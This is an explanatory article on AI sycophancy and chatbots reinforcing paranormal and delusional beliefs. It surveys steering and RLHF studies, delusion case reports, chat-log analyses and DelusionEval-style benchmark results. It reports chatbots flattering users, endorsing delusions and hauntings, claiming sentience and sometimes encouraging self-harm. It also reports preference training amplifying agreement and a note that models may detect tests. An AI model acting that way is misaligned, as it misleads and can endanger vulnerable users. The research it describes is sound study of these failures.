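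Guan found more direct evidence for this explanation by using the same public set of example replies to steer two other small models. Steering made them agree more that they had feelings, but also that they held a passport. In one model, the two effects were 3.5 and 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Kim and colleagues report that their steered models did nearly as well as before on a general-knowledge test, but the test was multiple-choice, so a habit of saying yes wouldn't necessarily lower the score.

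### How training rewards agreement

Ordinary users can't alter a model's internal activity, but preference training can also make a model more agreeable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

Developers use raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that agreement and apparent quality tend to go together in these choices, so the reward model learns to treat agreement as a merit.

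Training an assistant to score highly with a reward model can turn raters' slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters compare two equally good replies to a dream about a crash, one endorsing the premonition and one doubting it, and choose the endorsement 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the endorsement higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2.

In the standard theory of this training, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4. A model that used to endorse premonitions half the time would now endorse them 88% of the time, even though the raters were nearly indifferent.

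Real training balances many qualities at once, so the 88% should not be taken as an estimate for an actual assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of preference training, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the reward model, the training method or both are responsible for sycophancy. The problem has also occurred in practice. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering.

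*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that developers can't fix this by collecting more preferences, because the problem is asking people which of two replies is better. Developers can still change what they reward, as Anthropic did when it graded Claude's relationship advice against a written standard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes restricting the training so that the model can't end up agreeing with users more than it did before.

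### Supporting the person without stating the claim

A model can encourage a paranormal belief without expressing it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines *social sycophancy* as a model's general affirmation of the user, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. For example, if somebody writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted them but still told them what they hoped to hear.

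Suppose a woman cancels a trip after dreaming that her plane crashes. If the assistant tells her she was right to trust herself, it treats the dream as a good reason to stay home, even though it says nothing about precognition. Checking the reply only for false statements about the paranormal would miss this problem.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, labeled the replies to general advice questions. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

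For the general advice questions, the rate covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. That left 885 of the 3,027 questions for the median model. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper explains that human checkers could reliably confirm clear approval or disapproval, but not subtler forms. When the researchers also counted the other replies, the models still affirmed users more than people did.

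Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. Those who read a supportive reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. In the last, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

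The first experiment also varied whether replies sounded like a close friend or a machine, but this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. An assistant that endorses a premonition in neutral language could therefore influence a user as much as one that does so warmly. Training a model to be warmer is a different intervention because it can also change what the model says.

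These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The disputes were not about the paranormal, but a user who asks whether a dream was real could easily take an evasive answer the same way.

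People also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the same source again. If the people who rate replies for AI companies have similar tastes, preference training will reward this kind of support. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

### Evidence that fits what the user already thinks

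An assistant can also mislead a user while telling them only true things. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this can happen to a user who reasons perfectly well and whose only mistake is to assume that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world.

The user starts with some evidence, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). They pick one hypothesis, h\*, with more probable hypotheses more likely to be picked, and tell the assistant about it. The assistant replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁, and the user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

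p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The user multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the new evidence, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the assistant draws its evidence from the real world, the true hypothesis will make the best predictions in the long run, so its probability will approach 1 as long as it is among the hypotheses the user is considering.

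A sycophantic assistant instead draws its evidence from p(d | h\*), the distribution we would expect if the user's guess were correct. Batista and Griffiths prove that the user's resulting belief, averaged over all the guesses they might make and all the evidence they might then receive, equals the belief they started with. This is because the evidence comes from the user's own guess and contains no information about the world.

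Individual users still become more certain, because each one keeps hearing evidence for the same guess. If 1,000 people each think there is a 30% chance that their dreams foretell the future, about 300 will tell the assistant that their dreams do, and about 700 that they don't. After enough sycophantic replies, both groups will be nearly certain, and the split will still be 300 to 700 whether or not precognition exists.

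Batista and Griffiths tested this account on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants gave a guess and their confidence in it three times, and saw a new sequence after each of the first two.

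| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both "numbers that go up by two" and "even numbers", so it can't show people that the first guess is too narrow. A random sequence such as 14-2-8 shows this immediately. The ordinary chatbot performed much like one told to confirm people's guesses, and both left people more confident.

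In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions on choosing sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise. But each group had only about 100 people, so small differences could easily be luck, including the one between contradicting people's guesses (14.1%) and confirming them (8.4%).

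People who saw random sequences were also more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16%) than people who saw sequences that fitted their guess (2%). This may have affected the confidence comparison but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. It is harder to know whether the result applies to beliefs that people care about. Batista and Griffiths suggest that strong beliefs may be harder to shift, but that the effect could be larger on sensitive subjects, where developers train models to avoid giving offence.

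### A user who lists only the dreams that came true

Suppose a woman has had 60 memorable dreams, three of which matched later events. She tells an assistant about only those three and asks whether she is psychic. The three dreams fit both precognition and chance, and most of the evidence that could distinguish the two is in the 57 dreams she left out.

If 30% of a precognitive person's dreams would match a later event, compared with 5% of anybody else's, each match has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6, in favour of precognition. Each miss has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which counts slightly against it. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on how the assistant treats the missing dreams.

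| How the assistant treats the evidence | Likelihood ratio for precognition |
|---|---|
| It counts the three matches as if she had had no other dreams | 216 |
| It allows for her having picked three matches out of 60 dreams | 1.7 |
| It counts all 60 dreams, including the 57 misses | 1 to 168,000 |

The middle figure is low because somebody with no special ability would have a 58% chance of at least three matches in 60 dreams. Almost anybody with a good memory for dreams could therefore write a similar message. If the assistant calls the three dreams remarkable and asks whether she has had others like them, she will probably look for a fourth match. She has no reason to mention a miss unless the assistant asks how often she has had a vivid dream and nothing followed.

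The assistant can make the selection worse by adding examples of its own. It might offer stories of famous premonitions, or point out a detail of the third dream that fits the event better than she had noticed. Each addition could be accurate, but it wouldn't be independent support, because the assistant produced it in response to her belief.

### How a model's character can drift

Emotional conversations may weaken a model's doubts in another way. Developers train a model to be a helpful assistant by default, but it can also imitate many other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved away from this default.

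The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles and recorded its internal activity. They subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average when the model responded as itself, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were near the assistant's end, while ghosts, bards, hermits and prophets were towards the other. When the researchers pushed the models' activity far from the assistant's end, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

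To find out whether this also happens in ordinary use, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant's end when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Drift tended to follow messages in which the user disclosed something painful or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

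The length of the conversation seems to matter less than what the user has just written. A user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. A conversation that becomes steadily more emotional would therefore move the model away from the assistant's range, but a practical request can bring it back. In one example, Qwen was playing a criminal who sold inside information. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in about half of the attempts.

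In another example, a simulated user believed that Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen was cautious at first, but the user kept insisting that something more was going on. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was replying, "You're touching the edges of something real." It later called the user a pioneer.

Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with a technique they call activation capping, which stops a model's activity from moving too far from the assistant's end. This time, Qwen stayed cautious and did not encourage the belief. In a separate test, they tried to get harmful answers from the models with role-playing instructions. Capping reduced the harmful answers by nearly 60% without making the models noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or other standard tests.

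Drift isn't always harmful. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers used simulated users and openly available models that were not the most advanced. None of their conversations tested belief in premonitions or contact with the dead. Tests of models on delusional conversations come closer to testing such beliefs.

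Still, a woman who spends an evening telling an assistant about her father's death sends the kind of messages that preceded drift in these experiments. If she then asks whether a robin she saw was him, the reply may be more mystical than if she had asked at the start. Researchers could check this by asking a model the same question in a new conversation and at the end of a long one about the father's death.

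## What happens when chatbots reinforce unusual beliefs?

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots, and a few have been hospitalized. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, but most of the reported cases involve only delusions. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", which also leaves open whether the chatbot caused the delusions.

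Many of the best-known cases involve a supposed scientific discovery or a chatbot that seemed conscious. Two others involve the kind of belief people might once have taken to a medium.

### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe she was in contact with her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never been psychotic.

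She began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy" to "unlock" more.

ChatGPT said that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", so she could build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced that he had left a digital self, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something," and said that a door was waiting for her to "knock again in the right rhythm".

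"You're not crazy" could have meant only that it was natural to miss her brother and want to hear from him. The remark about the door went further, because it implied that something was behind it. It also gave her the kind of excuse a medium gives for failure. If her brother didn't answer, she must have knocked in the wrong rhythm. The chatbot's earlier denials were accurate, but they did little good once it started encouraging her to keep trying.

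A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking rapidly. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared up on an antipsychotic drug, and she went home after seven days.

Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, and used it for a form of therapy and for long conversations about whether a man liked her. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital, and afterwards planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

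It is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed to her psychosis. Lack of sleep and stimulant drugs are risk factors, she had a mood disorder, and she described herself as prone to magical thinking. She had also worked with language models, but understanding how they function didn't protect her. Her relapse is some evidence against blaming the chatbot, since Pierre and colleagues say it happened largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. But after reading her chat logs from before the first episode, they concluded that ChatGPT had helped to form her delusions. A chatbot can reply to a person's delusions, unlike a television, which people with psychosis sometimes believe is sending them messages.

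In an article from UCSF, where the doctors work, co-author Karthik Sarma sets out three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, just as taking a lot of showers is a sign that one of his patients is becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make psychosis start sooner or become more severe in someone already susceptible. We can't tell from a single case which of these is right.

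### The guardians, and a soulmate who never came

In March 2025, "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two with no known psychiatric history, asked ChatGPT for marriage advice. Later she asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, as people try to do with a Ouija board. ChatGPT replied, "You asked, and they're here", and said that "the guardians" were responding. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* on 13 June 2025, and *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, retells it for psychiatrists.

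She came to believe that her true partner was a guardian called Kael. In April this led to a physical fight with her husband, and the couple later divorced.

ChatGPT told Allyson that contact was taking place. It could have answered her question within a practice, by explaining what people who use Ouija boards believe happens, or offered to make up a message and label it as fiction. The evidence here is weaker than in the first case because it comes from a newspaper report rather than from doctors who had treated her. Jutla and colleagues warn that people with no psychiatric history may have an unnoticed vulnerability, and that media reports can't establish what caused an illness.

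Chatbots can also harm people who don't become psychotic. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small who went to a beach because ChatGPT had promised she would meet her soulmate there. Nobody came, and she sat sobbing in her car. ChatGPT, as a character called Solara, then told her the man wasn't ready yet and praised her courage in going. Small called this "every excuse in the book". ChatGPT later promised that her soulmate would also help her break into Hollywood, but a second planned meeting didn't happen either.

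Unlike most psychic predictions, this one named a place, so Small could see that it had failed. The excuse made the failure part of the story. She was still hopeful because she had invested so much in the life the chatbot had described.

Asking the chatbot whether it is telling the truth may not help. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old from Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real and whether it was just hyping him up, and it told him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. Each later answer came from the same chatbot, with the earlier reassurances still in the conversation, so asking again did not give him an independent check.

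Jutla and colleagues suspect that chatbots more often strengthen delusions than create them. People's belief in a delusional idea can range from slight suspicion to complete certainty, and they can still abandon it while they have doubts. A chatbot that restates the idea more fluently and in more detail could remove those doubts. This plausibly explains what happened to Brooks, who repeatedly raised doubts that ChatGPT answered.

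### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Individual stories usually include only a few lines of conversation, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The logs came from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from the users' families. Some participants responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group.

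The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as those in which a chatbot claims to have feelings, and used a Gemini model to label the logs. They also labelled a sample of 560 messages by hand, and Gemini's labels matched theirs about 78% of the time.

Nine of the 19 people had developed new pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four felt they had supernatural powers, and six had adopted rituals. One wrote at length as a prophet and tried to found a church. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

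The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and claimed to be sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of their messages were sycophantic in some way, but the researchers' definition of sycophancy includes summarising what a user has said to show understanding, as a good listener does. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often they endorsed something false.

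Users and chatbots also seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Moore told Harrison Dupré, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that conversations tended to last about twice as long after a chatbot expressed romantic interest or claimed to have feelings. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply involved would probably both prompt more of them and talk longer.

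The researchers themselves checked every message about suicide or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%, but they encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users sent 82 messages about violence towards others, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

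### Why these cases can't give a rate

Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. All 19 logs in the study therefore contained delusions, so we can't use this sample to estimate how many chatbot users develop them.

Larger collections of reports still don't show how often chatbots cause harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which involved delusions, and the Human Line Project says it has received 350 cases. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people had similar conversations without coming to harm. AI companies can look for warning signs across all their users, and their estimates for possible psychosis are well below 1%, but those figures don't show what caused the signs.

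We also can't prove from the logs that sycophancy caused the delusions. Suppose chatbots are sycophantic in 70% of their messages both to harmed users and to everyone else. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so sycophancy in a harmed user's log would not be evidence that it caused the delusion. If the rate for everyone else were 20%, the evidence would be much stronger. Even then, the delusion could be causing the sycophancy, because people who are becoming deluded may write messages that invite agreement.

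Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The comparison could show whether intense chatbot conversations came before or after the first symptoms. To tell whether the conversations caused the symptoms, the researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well.

In the existing logs, chatbots sometimes agreed with delusional beliefs over long periods and sometimes responded dangerously to people in crisis. Both behaviors are worth fixing whether or not the chatbot started the person's problems.

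### Replaying the conversations with other models

Much of the team then used the logs to test other models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They chose 589 conversation excerpts, most of them close to 20 messages long, from 18 people. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They scored and discarded that reply, then gave the model the original conversation up to the user's next message. Every model therefore responded to the same history, including the original chatbot's replies.

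A GPT-5.1 model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for 16 behaviours. Five of these concern sycophancy, four delusions, three the relationship with the user, and four whether the tested model encourages or discourages harm. The researchers counted a behaviour as present if the score reached a set threshold. A tested model's result is the percentage of its replies that reached the threshold.

Averaged across the four delusion-linked behaviours, GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, GPT-4o 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1%, but results for the individual behaviours differed widely.

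| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims to be sentient | Misrepresents its abilities | Uses themes such as awakening or emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 5.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 19.1% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 36.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 36.9% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 85.3% |
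| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.0% | 92.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright. Most of its 15.6% came from mystical language, which might still encourage a user but is a different fault from telling them their belief is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions in well over half its replies.

One published example resembles a question about a paranormal experience. A user had realised that a remembered event involving a car never happened, and wondered whether something had implanted the memory as a "vestibule vision" from outside reality. Grok agreed and said the user had "caught it with perfect clarity". It treated good evidence of an ordinary false memory as evidence of something supernatural.

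Newer models didn't always do better than older ones. Among OpenAI's models, the delusion-linked score rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Larger models didn't always do better either, since the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 11.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower when it reasoned at length before replying, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

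The percentages are much higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. This also makes the comparison with the original replies misleading. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, which scored 86.2% on the delusion-linked behaviours, yet it scored only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. Replies chosen for being bad will usually look worse than new replies from the same model. The original chatbot may also have used instructions, memories of earlier conversations or a version of the model that the replay lacked. The drop from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4 is better evidence of progress, because both scores come from the replay.

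On messages that people had also labelled, the automatic judge agreed with the majority about 80% of the time. Its *kappa*, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.51. Some behaviours are harder to judge. When the same team used Gemini as the judge in the chat-log study, its kappa for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was only 0.08. That behaviour makes up a quarter of the delusion-linked category, so small differences between models on the combined score mean little. The gap between 1.2% and 59.8% for endorsing delusions is much too large to dismiss as judging error.

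The judge also counted some harmless support as sycophancy. It gave GPT-5.4 Nano the maximum score for positive affirmation when the model congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety and asked what had helped. A model could therefore lower its sycophancy score by becoming colder without becoming more honest.

Moore and colleagues also caution that the replay can't show how a user would have responded to a better answer. They add that replacing real names with invented ones, sometimes with odd professional titles, may have allowed the models to detect the test.

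### Does a longer conversation make things worse?

To see whether longer conversations matter, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 more of the messages before each passage. Each extra 100 messages raised its delusion-linked score by about four points, even after they adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

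Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer conversation history made some models worse and others safer. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, a researcher played "Lee", an invented user with depression who gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five models all of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or none of it, followed by test messages. Human raters scored most replies for risky behaviour from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written them.

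GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns. GPT-5.2 treated Lee's earlier remarks as warning signs and sometimes apologised for not redirecting him sooner. Claude Opus 4.5 also did more to protect Lee when it had some history, by questioning his beliefs and directing him to other people.

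These results don't necessarily conflict with DelusionEval. The two teams tested different versions of GPT-5, and Lee's history may have contained clearer signs of illness than many real conversations do. Nicholls and colleagues used only one invented user and usually collected one reply from each model to each message, so their exact scores matter less than the large differences between models.

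Some of the test messages would have been alarming even at the start of a conversation. In one, sent with no conversation history, the user claimed that their reflection was a malevolent being. GPT-4o accepted this and suggested a paranormal investigator. Grok 4.1 Fast confirmed a haunting and told the user to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. With some conversation history, GPT-5.2 replied that reflections can't act independently and that such experiences can be symptoms of dissociation, severe anxiety or psychosis.

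GPT-5.2 often began by acknowledging the user's experience without accepting their explanation for it. In reply to a message about romantic feelings for the chatbot, it wrote, "What you're describing is real as an experience", before saying that it did not return them. Gemini 3 Pro more often tried to keep Lee safe by giving him reasons that assumed his delusion was true. For example, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers so that he could go on cataloguing glitches in the simulation. This might have protected him that day, but it also affirmed his belief that the glitches were real.

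### Is the app the same as the model?

Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection that lets one program send messages to another, while most people use an app or website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 56 ChatGPT conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played a user with beliefs about conspiracies, pseudoscience or personal grandeur, and two research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies.

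GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 was slightly worse on the website than through the API. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, so the improvement between the models also reached ordinary users. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

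The team also tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. DelusionEval's percentages therefore apply to particular versions on particular dates, and may not match what a user would have seen in the app.

### Recognising distress but missing the delusion

Other researchers have tested models with invented users. In 2025 Yeung and colleagues introduced Psychosis-Bench, a simulated test in which many models confirmed delusions. Shen and colleagues tested replies to messages with psychotic content. According to Nicholls and colleagues, such work shows that models can respond badly to delusional material even when no earlier conversation has pushed them toward doing so.

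These tests don't show whether a model fails because a user is very distressed or because the distress comes with a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by simulating each user twice. The two versions became equally distressed over 16 turns, but only one held a delusional belief. The researchers based 30 invented users on 40 reported cases and generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

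When the user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. One of the three, OLMo-3-7B, directed users in crisis to help in 37% of replies when the delusion was absent and 8% when it was present. The harm was greatest when the delusion was spiritual or messianic.

The models had detected the distress. When the researchers asked them to assess it before replying, the models rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88% of the delusional messages from the crisis stage. But a user who described self-harm as a spiritual step also gave a reason to approve of it, and the weaker models often replied as if that reason were valid.

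In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepting the user's premises were associated with fewer offers of help (a correlation of −0.44), but in the other conversations they were associated with slightly more (0.26). Models that often validated the user's feelings were also somewhat less likely to direct the user to help, but this was equally true with and without a delusion. These are only correlations, but they support treating a person's feelings separately from their explanation.

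The researchers also tried several ways to improve the four open models. The only one that clearly reduced agreement with delusions was having the model check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to respond. Asking it to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce agreement. A general safety instruction led models to suggest help more often, but its effect on agreement could have been due to chance. Models that first summarised the conversation were less likely to suggest help, perhaps because they were repeating the delusion to themselves.

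The successful method depends on the model recognising delusions, and some models were very bad at this. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from distressed users who had no delusion. An assistant that made the second mistake could easily treat a frightened or grieving person as mentally ill.

A model can score well on safety and still respond insensitively. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally unlikely to confirm a delusion, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings, scoring 0.71 to GPT-5.5's 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.5's replies show that a model can refuse to endorse a delusion without dismissing the person.

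GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests, and companies have since released other models. Results were uneven from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, which is a good reason to test each new model instead of assuming it is safer.

### What this means for someone with one odd dream

Someone who dreams about a crash and asks "Was it real?" is very different from most of the people in these studies. A delusion is a fixed belief, whereas this user is asking a question and may readily accept an ordinary answer. They also haven't spent weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them. We therefore can't infer from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.8% or GPT-5.4's 1.2% how often either model would have endorsed a premonition. A model may recognise an elaborate delusion as dangerous and still tell someone who describes a single dream that they have a gift, because the message about the dream looks harmless.

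The closest evidence comes from test messages that Nicholls and colleagues sent with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o and Grok both immediately accepted the claim that a mirror was haunted, so a model can endorse a paranormal explanation without a long conversation first. But a malevolent reflection is a much stranger claim than a dream that seemed to come true, and neither model represents the best current assistants.

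The likely harm is also different. A person who is told that their dream was a premonition is more likely to cancel a flight, worry about a relative or pay more attention to the next dream than to become psychotic. None of these studies measured such effects.

Still, Allyson began by asking for marriage advice, and the woman who looked for her brother also asked some mundane questions. An assistant can't tell from a first message which conversations will develop like theirs. If it tells the dreamer that the dream foretold the crash, the dreamer may build on that claim in the next message, and the assistant will later have to repeat it or take it back.

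## When is an unusual experience a sign of illness?

Most people who have an unusual experience are not psychotic, and many find the experience comforting. An assistant that treated every reported sign from a dead relative as a possible symptom would alarm many healthy people. The experience itself is usually less informative than how the person interprets it, whether it frightens them, and how they are sleeping and getting on with others.

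### How common are these experiences?

Many widowed people sense their dead partner. *Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement* (Kamp, Steffen and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 47% and 82% of bereaved people have had at least one such experience, depending on the study. *Hallucinations in Healthy Older Adults* describes the studies behind both figures. Rees found such experiences in 46.7% of 293 people, and Grimby in 82% of 50 older adults. In both studies the most common experience was feeling the partner's presence (39% in Rees's study and 52% in Grimby's). Fewer people had seen (14% and 26%) or heard (13% and 30%) their partner, and very few had felt their touch.

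Part of the range probably comes from how the questions were worded. Grimby asked whether the partner had been with the person "in some way", and anyone who has felt less alone for a moment could say yes to that. Kamp and colleagues point out that researchers have no validated measure of these experiences and that many studies recruit through advertisements, which may attract people with striking stories. But the experiences are also common in general surveys. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans report interacting with dead relatives in dreams or other ways* (2023) reports that 34% of US adults had felt the presence of a dead relative in the past year.

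Most bereaved people in Western studies who sense the dead find the experience pleasant or helpful, though a significant minority have mixed feelings or find it distressing, for example because they hear a hostile voice. People who have these experiences also tend to be lonelier, more anxious and more depressed than other bereaved people. This may be because those who miss their partner most are more likely to sense them. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the great majority of these experiences are harmless, but they found no study that directly examined how the experiences relate to psychosis.

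Hearing voices or seeing things outside bereavement is less common. Researchers call a hallucination or delusion-like belief a *psychotic experience*, even in people who are otherwise well. *Psychotic Experiences in the General Population* (McGrath, Saha and colleagues, 2015) analysed interviews with 31,261 adults in 18 countries, excluding people who reported a diagnosis of psychosis or mania or had taken antipsychotic drugs for their experiences. Of the adults included, 5.8% had had a psychotic experience at some time and 2.0% had had one in the past year. Among those who had ever had one, 64% had had five or fewer in their lives.

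The interviewers asked about voices, visions and four kinds of delusion-like belief, such as the belief that someone was controlling the person's mind. They did not count anything that happened only when the person was dreaming, half asleep, drunk or on drugs. A dream about a car crash would not count as a psychotic experience, however accurate it seemed.

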